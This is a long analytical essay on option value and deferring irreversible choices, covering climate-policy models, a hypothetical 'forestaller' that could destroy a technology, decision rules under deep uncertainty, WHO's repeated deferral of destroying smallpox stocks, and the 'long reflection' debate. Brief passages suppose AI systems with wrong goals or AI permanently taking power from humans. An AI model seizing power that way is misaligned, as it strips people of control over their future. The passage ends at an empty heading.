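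On climate policy, the OECD notes that governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but that waiting may allow irreversible warming. People have used the unrecoverable spending to argue for delay and the risk of irreversible warming to argue for early action.

In 1996 the economist Charles Kolstad modelled both effects together and found that being unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions could matter more. A government that learns it has emitted too much can usually correct this by emitting less later. The exception is when even stopping completely would not make up for the excess. But it can't turn an unnecessary wind farm back into money, so the expectation of learning more could justify doing less now. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph argued in 1997 that the conclusion of Arrow, Fisher and Henry does not automatically apply to global warming, and that the prospect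 of better information could justify either higher or lower emissions today.

These results depend on damage increasing fairly smoothly with warming. If an ice sheet starts to collapse at some unknown temperature, lower emissions afterwards may not save it. In that case *L* is large, and acting early may keep more options open. In Kolstad's models, a temporary carbon tax could also be better than a permanent one, because a government can change it when it knows more. So a government may not have to choose between an irreversible action and doing nothing.

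### The forestaller's choice

A forestaller that could destroy the capacity to develop a technology is in a similar position to the Federal Power Commission. Destroying the capacity is like building the dam, because it removes something that may turn out to be valuable. Using the same numbers, the technology might be worth 100 or 10. Destroying the capacity gives 10 now, by preventing early accidents, and 50 later, because the world is safer without the technology. The forestaller should wait, because waiting is worth 70 and destroying the capacity now is worth 60.

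A canyon stays where it is while people think, but a technology spreads. Its developers might hide it, move it underground or share it with so many others that nobody can stop it any more. If there is a probability *q* that the forestaller loses its power to act while it waits, then with that probability the world gets an average of 46 from the technology instead of 70. Waiting is then worth

70 − 24*q*,

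which is still better than acting now if *q* is less than about 42%.

That is a high threshold because a disappointing technology is still worth 10 in this example. Now suppose that a bad outcome would be worth −200. If the forestaller keeps its power to act, waiting is still worth 70, because it will destroy the capacity as soon as it learns that the technology is harmful. But if it loses that power, the average result is

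0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−200) = −80.

Waiting is then better only if *q* is below about 7%. Whether waiting is a mistake therefore depends on the chance that the forestaller will find out too late to act, not just on whether the technology is harmful.

That chance is easy to underestimate. The CIA expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came, so an American official who planned to decide in 1951 would have been wrongly confident of deciding in time.

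The calculation also assumes that destroying the capacity is irreversible. Most of the attacks on nuclear programmes did not achieve this. Suppose people could rebuild the technology at a cost *c* if it turned out to be worth 100. Destroying the capacity now would then be worth

10 + 0.4 × (100 − *c*) + 0.6 × 50 = 80 − 0.4*c*.

This is more than 70 if *c* is less than 25. A forestaller therefore has less reason to wait if others can easily repair its mistake. But this assumes people will rebuild the technology only if it is beneficial. If they can also rebuild a harmful one, destroying it early gains much less than the formula suggests.

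Learning is harder for the forestaller too. Biologists and anglers can study a canyon without flooding it, but people learn about a new technology largely by developing and using it, which may be what makes it dangerous. Destroying the technology ends most of that learning. A forestaller that wants to wait may therefore need something in between, such as allowing research but not use. The holders of the last stocks of smallpox virus have spent decades putting off a similar decision about whether to destroy them.

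Someone also has to assign the values of 100 and 10. The electricity companies, the anglers and the Commission at least belonged to one country, whose elected legislature made the final decision. A forestaller might put a value of 10 on a technology that people in other countries would value at 100, and those people would have no vote. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when philosophers discuss option value for humanity as a whole.

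### When nobody knows the probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree that the canyon has a 40% chance of being valuable, but they may not need to. If the probability is *p*, waiting and learning is worth 50 + 50*p*, which is more than 60 whenever *p* is above 20%. So someone who thinks the probability is 30% and someone who thinks it is 90% should both wait. The choice is harder if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 20%, or if waiting could cause a serious loss with an unknown probability.

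Minimax regret is a decision rule that uses no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the result someone gets and the best result they could have had if they had known the truth. The rule is to choose the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

| Action | Canyon proves worth 100 | Canyon proves worth 10 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 (regret 40) | 60 (regret 0) | 40 |
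| Wait and learn | 100 (regret 0) | 50 (regret 10) | 10 |

Here the rule favours waiting, but maximin, which sounds even more cautious, favours building. Maximin means choosing the action with the best worst case. Building guarantees 60 and waiting might yield only 50, so being cautious and keeping options open can require different choices.

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from plans instead of probabilities. Analysts test each plan in a wide range of possible futures, find where it performs badly, and try to improve it. They look for a plan that does acceptably well in almost all of those futures, even if it is rarely the best. If they accept a regret of up to 20, waiting is acceptable whether or not the canyon is valuable, but building now is unacceptable if it is.

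Someone who uses imprecise probabilities gives a range instead of a single figure. If the chance that the canyon is valuable lies between 25% and 50%, waiting is worth between 62.5 and 75, which is always more than the 60 from building. If the range is from 10% to 50%, waiting is worth between 55 and 75, so it could be better or worse than building.

All three approaches can therefore support waiting when it is safe. The table compares the results if waiting might also cause a loss of 100. For imprecise probabilities, it uses the narrower range for the canyon and a range of 0 to 10% for the chance of loss.

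| Approach | Waiting is safe | Waiting might cause a loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Wait | Build now, however unlikely the loss |
| Robust decision making | Wait | Neither plan is acceptable, so look for another |
| Imprecise probabilities | Wait | No clear answer |

Under minimax regret, the worst case for waiting is now that the canyon is worth 10 and the loss occurs. The government ends up with −50 when it could have had 60, a regret of 110. The greatest regret from building is still 40. The rule leads the government to build whenever the possible loss is greater than 30, even if its probability is one in a million. An official who used expected values would ignore such a small chance of losing 100.

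Another awkward feature of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose waiting is safe again, but engineers propose a much larger dam that would be worth 95 if the canyon is ordinary and nothing if it is valuable. Its greatest regret is 100, so it would not be chosen under this rule. But it raises the best possible result for an ordinary canyon from 60 to 95, which raises the greatest regret from waiting to 45. The greatest regret from the original dam is still 40, so the government should now build that dam instead of waiting.

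Robust decision making gives analysts a reason to redesign the choice. For example, the government might pay 3 to monitor for signs of the loss, and build immediately if they appear. If the warning always comes in time, this plan yields 97 if the canyon is valuable, and 47 if it is ordinary or if there is a warning. Its greatest regret is 13, so it passes the test in every case and is also the best choice under minimax regret. But a warning might never come from places that inspectors can't visit, such as Iran's bombed nuclear sites, and monitoring doesn't make waiting acceptable if the loss can come without warning.

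With imprecise probabilities, waiting when a loss is possible is worth between 52.5 and 75 on average. People could choose the plan with the higher worst-case average, which is building, since 60 is more than 52.5. Or they could accept the default, meaning whatever happens if nobody decides. In Hells Canyon, the river kept flowing if the Commission did nothing. If a technology is already under development, doing nothing lets the developers continue. Under the second rule, whoever chooses the default therefore makes the decision, and the same imprecise probabilities could leave the canyon preserved and a dangerous technology unrestrained.

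The OECD points out that waiting may still help when probabilities are unknown, because people may learn them. That is a good reason to prefer steps that are temporary and informative and sacrifice little. But all three approaches require a list of possible outcomes and a value for each. In 1970 officials could count the anglers in Hells Canyon and had a century of experience with dams, whereas a forestaller considering a new technology may not know what its main uses would be.

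The problem is worst when both choices could lead to enormous losses. Suppose a technology might be worth 1,000 instead of 100, and waiting might cause a loss of 1,000. The greatest regret is 940 from destroying the capacity and 1,010 from waiting, so under minimax regret the forestaller should destroy it. If the technology might instead be worth 1,100, the regret from destroying the capacity rises to 1,040 and the forestaller should wait, so a 10% change in a figure that nobody can justify reverses the decision.

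## The last stocks of smallpox virus

Governments have been putting off the destruction of the last known stocks of smallpox virus since 1993. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared it eradicated. According to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*, the Assembly also directed all laboratories except one centre in the United States and one in the Soviet Union to destroy their stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox.

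The two collections are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, explains that the samples are frozen but would be infectious if thawed correctly. The virus is part of what is needed to make a smallpox weapon, and possibly part of what is needed to develop defences against one.

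### Three decades of deferrals

WHO first planned to destroy both stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In September 1994 its ten-member expert committee unanimously favoured destruction. The members thought the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the value of research, especially as scientists had alternatives to the live virus (Kreeger, *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*). The Assembly agreed to the destruction in 1996 but has put it off ever since.

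| Year | What the Assembly decided | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999 | Limited research on tests, drugs and a safer vaccine |
| 1999 | Keep them until 2002 at the latest | Experts' advice on what research was necessary, and the research itself |
| 2002 | Keep them temporarily, with no end date | Results that would allow agreement on a date |
| 2007 | Keep them and review the research in 2010 | The review |
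| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, but set no date | "Crucial" research results |
| 2014 | Set no date | Experts' advice on synthetic biology |
| 2016 | Discuss destruction again in 2019 | Advice on whether research still needed live virus |
| 2019 | Set no date, after discussing up to five more years of research | Further research |
| 2024 | Keep them, with a review planned for 2029 | Further research on smallpox and mpox, a related disease |

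WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that the 1999 decision had a firm deadline. When it was clear that researchers would not finish in time, the World Health Assembly dropped the deadline. Its resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), still required research to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited", but said a new date should follow only when the results allowed a consensus. A country that wanted to keep the virus could then do so by not agreeing to a date. In 2011, for example, the American government wanted another five years, and the Assembly deferred the decision again.

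In 2011 the Assembly still affirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but by 2024 it was endorsing their "continuing retention". The next review will be in 2029 "or sooner as needed", according to *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, WHO's page about the committee that oversees research on the virus.

### Escape, misuse and forgotten vials

Destroying the last stocks would remove the risk of the virus escaping from the laboratories that hold it. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The two laboratories that hold the virus today are far more secure. WHO inspected the CDC's laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO 2026). But fewer people are now immune, and most people under 45 have never had a smallpox vaccine, according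 to Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn*.

Research on the virus can also create dangers. A campaigners' briefing reproduced in Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* says that governments reacted with grave concern in 2005 to American plans to genetically engineer variola. WHO's current rules forbid such engineering. In 2014 the physician Gareth Williams argued that the intact virus was "pretty redundant as a research tool", because researchers had sequenced many strains and could make the important proteins separately (The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*).

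*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, a 2011 article that favours destruction, adds the political argument that hostile governments might use the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own. It also argues that if the two countries destroyed the stocks, everyone would know that any new case of smallpox was deliberate.

That last argument was soon refuted. In June 2014, 16 old vials turned up at the US National Institutes of Health, and six of them contained live variola, including a previously unknown strain. Staff analysed them and then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). A new case could therefore come from a forgotten vial. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that the vials had been there for more than 60 years, and concludes that nobody can be confident that other countries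 have no variola, knowingly or not.

Undeclared stocks are a good reason to prepare for smallpox. To justify keeping the official stocks, supporters of retention also have to show that researchers need live virus for those preparations.

### What researchers have done with the virus

Drugs are the hardest part of those preparations to test, because there are no patients and variola naturally infects only people. The Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Treatments* (2011) reported that the American drug regulator was unsure whether companies could test treatments on animals infected with related viruses. In July 2018 the regulator approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, after it worked in monkeys and rabbits infected with such viruses. Researchers had also tested it in monkeys infected with variola, but the regulator judged the drug's effectiveness by the studies of related viruses. WHO counts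 the drug as progress under its variola research programme, but the main evidence that it worked in animals did not depend on the retained stocks.

Much the same is true of vaccines, which contain vaccinia, a relative of variola. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, some governments used smallpox vaccines and drugs against it. From 2022 to 2024, 128 countries reported about 125,000 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025), and member states named the help against mpox as a benefit of variola research. But Japan had licensed one of the vaccines, LC16, in 1975, before smallpox was eradicated. Live variola may have helped researchers check how well such vaccines work, but they did not need it to develop them.

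The CDC has listed eight of its own approved projects that use live virus: three on treatments, two on vaccines, two on diagnostic tests and one on a mouse model. WHO's committee votes on this work every year and looks for good results with related viruses and a specific need for variola. In *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*, Moss and Smith (2021) introduce a published study from the mouse project and acknowledge that such research is controversial. A mouse that could catch smallpox might make it easier to test drugs against the real virus.

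The two laboratories have also been sequencing their samples, a task that can be finished. Sequencing does not always require growing the virus. In 2020 CDC staff sequenced 20 original specimens without growing it, according to a CDC report reposted on a forum as *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus*.

### What the committee still wants

The committee's view of what requires live virus has changed several times. In September 2018 a majority saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved. Members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. A majority still wanted it for developing drugs, and the committee particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat.

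Five years later the committee called live virus essential for all three, and for finishing the sequencing. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) summarises these needs, including vaccines that have fewer side effects and are easier to mass-produce. According to WHO's January 2024 report, the committee thought circumstances had changed, partly because of the mpox outbreak, declining immunity and advances in synthetic biology. In November 2024 the committee narrowed its position slightly, recommending that developers of rapid tests use as little live virus as possible.

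Developing a second drug is the best remaining reason to keep the stocks. Doctors have seen resistance to tecovirimat in a few mpox patients who needed long treatment, and Dagens reports two studies in which the drug was safe but did not speed recovery from mpox. These results make it risky to rely on tecovirimat alone, though they do not show that it would fail against smallpox. Russia approved another drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022, but it works in a similar way. A third, brincidofovir, has safety problems that may limit its use. WAM's *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Russian official announced the registration of a "new" smallpox drug from VECTOR. This drug appears to be NIOCH-14, and if so, the gap that the committee identified in 2018 remains.

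### Horsepox and the return of a destroyed virus

Destroying the stocks no longer looks like the final step in eradicating smallpox, because a research team has made horsepox, a relative of variola, from synthetic DNA. WHO's committee heard about this in 2016, and the team published its work in January 2018. Nobody has reported making variola in this way. But WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) reports that an expert group that met in 2015 concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased, and the horsepox work made that conclusion much harder to dismiss.

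WHO's rules forbid any attempt to produce live variola from DNA. Only the two authorised laboratories may hold more than 20% of its genome. WHO wants governments to write these rules into their own laws or safety guidelines, but it cannot enforce them.

Destroying a virus is easier to reverse if the virus can be remade. A government that later needed live variola could seek permission to have a laboratory recreate it, and in an outbreak doctors could collect it from patients. In 2021 the committee noted that one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its published sequence before reporting any cases (WHO). But nobody could recreate a strain that had never been sequenced, so its loss would be permanent.

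Destroying the stocks also gives less protection, because the knowledge survives, as it did after the attacks on nuclear programmes. The people best able to undo the decision might include those the Assembly most wants to stop.

If people can synthesize the virus, destroying the official stocks removes a smaller share of the total risk. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each year the stocks carry a 0.02% risk of an accidental outbreak and a 0.03% risk that someone steals the virus and releases it, while all other sources add 0.01%. Destroying the stocks would cut the total from 0.06% to 0.01%, removing five-sixths of the risk. If synthesis raised the risk from other sources to 0.15%, the total would be 0.2%, and destruction would remove only a quarter of it. If everyone who would have stolen the virus made it instead, their 0.03% risk would remain, and destruction would remove only a tenth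 of the total.

In each case, destroying the stocks would still remove the 0.02% risk of an accident. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* therefore goes too far in calling destruction "pointless". Whether that small reduction in risk justifies destroying the stocks depends on how much doing so would harm the research.

Synthesis may also make the research more valuable. In 2014 Jimmy Kolker, an American health official, said synthetic biology had made the government less sure that its defences would work, according to The Scientist. Existing drugs and vaccines might be less effective against an altered form of variola. This is a good argument for having several different drugs, but a weaker one for keeping natural strains, which might not show how an altered virus would behave.

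Campaigners for destroying the stocks draw the opposite lesson. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, argues that if governments had destroyed the stocks in 1996, nobody could synthesise variola now, because nobody had sequenced it by then. In fact, researchers had published the genome of one strain in 1993. But the activists are right that waiting had a downside. The virus was kept partly so that researchers could sequence it, and the published sequences help make re-creation possible. The Assembly can still call for the stocks to be destroyed, but destroying them now would achieve much less than it would have in 1993.

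### Purposeful deferral or drift?

Researchers learned something during every long extension, but that alone doesn't justify the extensions, because researchers in an open laboratory will nearly always learn something. As with the dam, waiting is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision. It is reasonable to require anyone who proposes a deferral to name the information they expect and the date by which they expect it. If the date passes without the information, they should have to justify waiting again.

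The 1999 deferral comes close to passing. It had a deadline, and a new group of experts was to say which research was necessary. The 2002 deferral fails because it had no date. In 2007 the Assembly asked for a review by a particular year, but it still put off the decision once the review was finished. The People's Health Movement complained in its 2012 *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of approved projects was growing even though the review had effectively found the research programme nearly complete. The activists wanted the virus destroyed, so they may have read the review too favourably to their own case, but *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* also described the research agenda as "largely fulfilled".

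The next two deferrals were better. In 2014 governments asked what synthetic biology meant for smallpox, and the experts met in June 2015 and answered. In 2016 the Assembly asked whether research still needed live virus and planned to return to the subject in 2019. The committee answered in time, but its view that new vaccines did not need live virus had no visible effect on the stocks, and by 2023 vaccines were back on the list.

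The 2024 decision sets a year for the next review but doesn't specify any result that would lead to destroying the virus. The committee has said that developing more drugs is not a short-term task, which is probably true but could justify keeping the virus almost indefinitely. More specific goals are possible. For example, the research programme for 2020 to 2023 called for the CDC to sequence 40 samples and for VECTOR to sequence 50 of its remaining 88 (WHO), so anyone could check whether they had done it.

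Options are valuable partly because of surprises, and supporters of retention could point out that nobody could have predicted the 2022 mpox outbreak. But the same argument would justify keeping every dangerous virus forever. Mpox is also a poor example, since the vaccines that governments used against it contained vaccinia, not the smallpox virus.

The early deferrals were mostly a sound use of option value, and so was the pause to study synthesis. Most of the other deferrals happened by default. Keeping the virus may still be the right choice if a second drug depends on it, but the Assembly has never required the two laboratories' governments to show this by a fixed date. Before the 2029 review, the committee could list the samples still to be sequenced and the drugs that need testing on live variola, with a deadline for each. Governments could agree in advance to destroy the stocks after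 those deadlines unless someone identified another good reason to wait.

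## Postponing humanity's lasting choices: the long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection", a period of perhaps thousands of years in which humanity would postpone all of its most important irreversible decisions while people work out what is worth aiming for. The World Health Assembly has done this on a smaller scale, postponing one irreversible decision since the 1990s.

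Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a strategy for humanity in three phases, the second of which is the long reflection. The first is to reach existential security, where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as any event that leaves humanity with only bad futures, such as extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. In the third phase, people would act on what they had learned during the reflection.

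A low risk of catastrophe is not enough to keep humanity safe in the long run if it never falls further. In Ord's example, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *What is existential security?*, a risk of 1% per century would give humanity only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, a world government could become permanent if its risk of collapse kept falling, so institutions that made humanity safe might also become very hard to remove.

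Ord guesses that the reflection would need to last centuries or more. In 2018 interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or a period of perhaps a million years. By then people would have far more intelligence and scientific knowledge than they do now. AI systems could supply arguments, but MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He would leave the judgements to people, or pass them to AI very gradually.

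He hopes that well-informed people would converge on an answer if there is one. If they didn't, they could compromise. He mentions the possibility of giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade.

During a long reflection, distant galaxies would keep moving out of reach as the universe expands. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. Humanity would therefore lose about 0.0002% of what it could ever reach by waiting 10,000 years, and about 0.02% by waiting a million years.

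MacAskill has since broadened the proposal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his word for a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He distrusts plans for a perfect society because past ones look terrible today. But he thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because superintelligence would bring many at once and people would need some way to rank them. A viatopia might keep a wide range of futures possible, help better arguments to win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. These aims are in some tension, because the arrangements that keep other choices open would themselves be very hard to change.

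### The argument from moral uncertainty

MacAskill starts from past mistakes. Aristotle thought seriously about ethics and was ahead of his time on many issues, but he defended slavery because he believed that some people could not live well without it. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Thoughtful people in the past confidently held moral views that now seem abominable, so people today are probably making serious mistakes too.
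2. Some choices would make those mistakes permanent, or extremely costly to correct.
3. People with more time and knowledge could find at least some of the mistakes.
4. Those people would be willing and able to act on what they found.
5. Waiting would cost little compared with what is at stake.
6. Humanity should therefore postpone such choices and study the questions first.

History supports the first premise well. The third is weaker, because people may not make moral progress just by thinking. Opposition to slavery grew partly out of revolts, political campaigns and the testimony of formerly enslaved people. A society that avoided all major change might lose the experiences that expose its mistakes.

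The fifth premise depends on reaching existential security first. If the risk of catastrophe were still 1% per century, a reflection of 10,000 years would carry a 63% chance of catastrophe. Ord's figure for lost galaxies also leaves out the people who would live through the reflection, some of whom would want to do things it forbade.

The argument fails without the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. The most important objection to option value, discussed below, is that this premise is false in the very futures where it matters most.

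### What someone would have to prevent

Some events could end the reflection before it achieved anything, and early space settlement is the clearest example. Forethought's essay on path dependence estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely, so a single project that nobody stopped might decide who owned much of the universe.

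Someone would also have to prevent any group from making its own rule permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that armed forces should use AI from several suppliers, that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, and that more than one branch of government should oversee military AI. He does not want any country, even a democracy, to dominate the world, because a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed people to work or fight.

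Irreversible changes to people's own minds would be the hardest to police. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could shake it. A party member might prove her loyalty by making it permanent, and others might feel pressure to do the same. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation. These changes could happen in private, and the people who had made them would never want to undo them.

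MacAskill relies mainly on existing states to provide the restraint. They could ban the use of certain resources in space, require several countries to approve each claim, or agree on limits that would apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A clause in a new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, while hardly anyone expects to need it.

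He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless governments renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

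Unlike a satellite network, a ban on settling space needs every country to take part. A capable state that refused to sign could take what the others had left alone, unless they were prepared to stop it. Keeping options open may therefore require a forestaller. *Long reflection*, a reference page on the EA Forum, reports a related criticism that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly involve large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement, the very decisions people were supposed to make during the reflection. Soares's plan to end the emergency first and choose the future later has the same difficulty.

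The restraint could take very different forms, and the table compares a minimal arrangement with a strong one.

| | Minimal arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | A short list of steps, such as settling other star systems or seizing permanent power | Every change that would be very costly to reverse, including gradual social change |
| Who enforces it | States, under treaties | An authority above all states |
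| How it ends | Automatically, unless states renew it | When the authority, or a worldwide consensus, decides to end it |
| Main danger | A state outside the treaties, or a step missing from the list, decides the future | The authority never lets the reflection end |

Ord prefers something close to the minimal arrangement. He worries that a single world state could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses that humanity could be safer with only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

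Whether that would be enough depends partly on how long the reflection has to last. An arrangement with a 0.1% risk of failing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but to have the same chance of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 95,000. Treaties might conceivably meet the first standard. Nobody has ever built an institution that met the second. Such an institution would be close to a singleton, and people would have little means of stopping it.

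### Option value where it is most needed

MacAskill uses moral uncertainty as an additional argument for preventing human extinction. Suppose people don't know whether the future will be good or bad overall. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more and then decide not to spread through space, or even decide to end civilisation. Extinction can't be reversed, so survival seems to keep both options open.

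A 2023 forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, collects arguments against this reasoning. People in a terrible future would probably lack either the power or the wish to stop it. If they had both, it is hard to see why their world would have become so terrible.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that people would give up settling space for moral reasons only if they knew more than people do today and were fairly unselfish. But such people would probably settle space fairly decently anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals. These agents would make worse decisions than people could make now, so leaving the decision about settling space to them gains nothing.

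The researcher Lukas Gloor makes a similar argument about moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. If people today concentrate on survival and leave moral philosophy to their descendants, those descendants will act on such a view only if they are thoughtful, altruistic and willing to change course. In that case, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from unexpected failures that become irreversible, not from choices made after years of careful thought.

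Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, describes two ways this could happen. Settlers might leave Earth before people had reflected enough, and then be too far apart to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans.

Kit, a commenter on *The option value of civilization* (technicalities 2019), suggests quantifying the point using the chance that future people would end the world if it were bad and the chance that they would let it continue if it were good. In this made-up example, extinction has a value of 0.

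| Kind of future | Probability | Value | Chance that people would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 100 | 0% |
| Mildly bad | 20% | −10 | 90% |
| Terrible | 10% | −580 | 0% |

If nobody could end a bad future, survival would have an average value of 10. If people could end every bad future, the average would be 70, so the option to end them would be worth 60. With the chances in the table, the average is 11.8 and the option is worth only 1.8, because the bad futures people would end, though they are the majority, are those where ending them hardly matters.

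Survival is still better than extinction in this example. But if the terrible future had a value of −700, the average would be −0.2 even with the option. Someone who assumed that later generations could end any bad future would still calculate an average of 70.

This objection applies to only one argument for reducing extinction risk. It doesn't show that extinction would be good or that flexibility is pointless. The post says that people should not consider increasing the risk of extinction, but should put some effort into improving the future if humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still conclude, for other reasons, that preventing extinction is good on balance. One commenter asked for a different title because readers might take the current one to mean that trying to increase option value never works.

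A rule against coups, or a treaty that delays space settlement, is meant to prevent a terrible future, so it does not rely on the victims of that future to end it. In the example, moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the good one would be worth 6.8, almost four times as much as the option. The objection is therefore a good reason for supporters of the long reflection to care about who governs, since survival alone will not produce people who can reflect and act on their conclusions.

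Gloor accepts that some of the argument from option value survives:

- Even after a long reflection, there would still be some risk of suffering for thoughtful people to reduce.
- Later generations will know more about the world, and might discover that leaving space alone allows more suffering than settling it would.
- If many people come to care most about achieving very good futures, that may itself be a sign that the future contains more of what they value than it now appears to.

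He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Someone who sees only a small chance that achieving good futures matters most should not make preventing extinction a top priority for this reason alone. He thinks option value becomes highly relevant once that chance is reasonably large.

### Who would make the choice later?

Even a humane and careful society might use its options badly. One commenter on the 2023 post argues that keeping options open works best for a person who will make the later choice herself. Humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what she would want, even after long thought, such as punishing its enemies without mercy or accepting an enormous risk of suffering for enormous benefits. The commenter compares this to an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and first reflects on whether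 they should be green or blue.

In the Hells Canyon example, the value of waiting depends heavily on who makes the later choice. Waiting was worth 70 and building at once was worth 60, but waiting would be worth only 26 if the later official always made the worse choice after learning the canyon's value. Waiting is therefore better than building at once only if the chance of getting such an official is below about 23%.

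The best reply to this objection is that somebody will choose in any case. Without a long reflection, whoever has power at the time will choose, probably knowing less than people would after one. So the objection counts against waiting only if the present choosers are better than their likely successors. That could be true if a dictator is about to take over. But every forestaller has a motive to believe it, because it justifies acting now and alone, so a forestaller should require much stronger evidence than its own low opinion of its successors.

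### Could such a period happen, and would it end?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson argues that a ban on irreversible change would have to cover far more than its supporters expect. People's small decisions influence one another and, within a few decades, often add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous sacrifice. Preventing this for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks such control would really amount to world government.

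He also doubts that the period would end. People would grow used to a static world in which everyone debated values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks why people who could carry on a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

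Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that humanity could choose a long reflection at all. He argues that civilisation will probably follow its immediate interests, and that to think otherwise may be an illusion of control. Even if a long reflection took place, people might never agree, or malevolent people might take it over. He concludes that it cannot replace careful thought now, and that pursuing it takes resources away from more urgent problems.

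Hanson's first objection is convincing against the strong arrangement but less so against the minimal one. Ord worries about actions that could plausibly determine large parts of the future permanently, and many irreversible changes, such as knocking down a house, don't do that. But separating the two kinds of action would be hard in practice, and a committee that did so would have a great deal of power.

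MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, responds to doubts about whether a long reflection is feasible by proposing small first steps. The country that leads in AI could pause its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and then several more. Or it could invite representatives from every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI, which they might adopt for a single year and then renegotiate. Under this plan, nobody has to decide in advance how long the reflection will last, which might be months or thousands of years.

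A month is much easier to imagine than a million years, and the leading country might be able to pause for that long without losing its lead. But the plan does less to show that the process would go well. MacAskill presents it as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, the process by which a government uses each period in power to secure a longer one. A commenter objected that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, could equally describe a gradual slide into lock-in. Another warned that people who want rapid progress would oppose even a one-month pause because they would see it as the first step towards an endless one.

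The rules for renewing the reflection would matter a great deal. Suppose there are 20 powers, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a given proposal. If ending the reflection requires unanimity, the chance that it ends is only about 12%, which is Hanson's worry. If continuing requires unanimity, the reflection has the same low chance of surviving its first renewal. With a three-quarters majority, either proposal would pass about 99% of the time. That would protect the reflection from a few stubborn members, provided that the most powerful ones accepted losing a vote.

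### Can anyone tell which acts keep options open?

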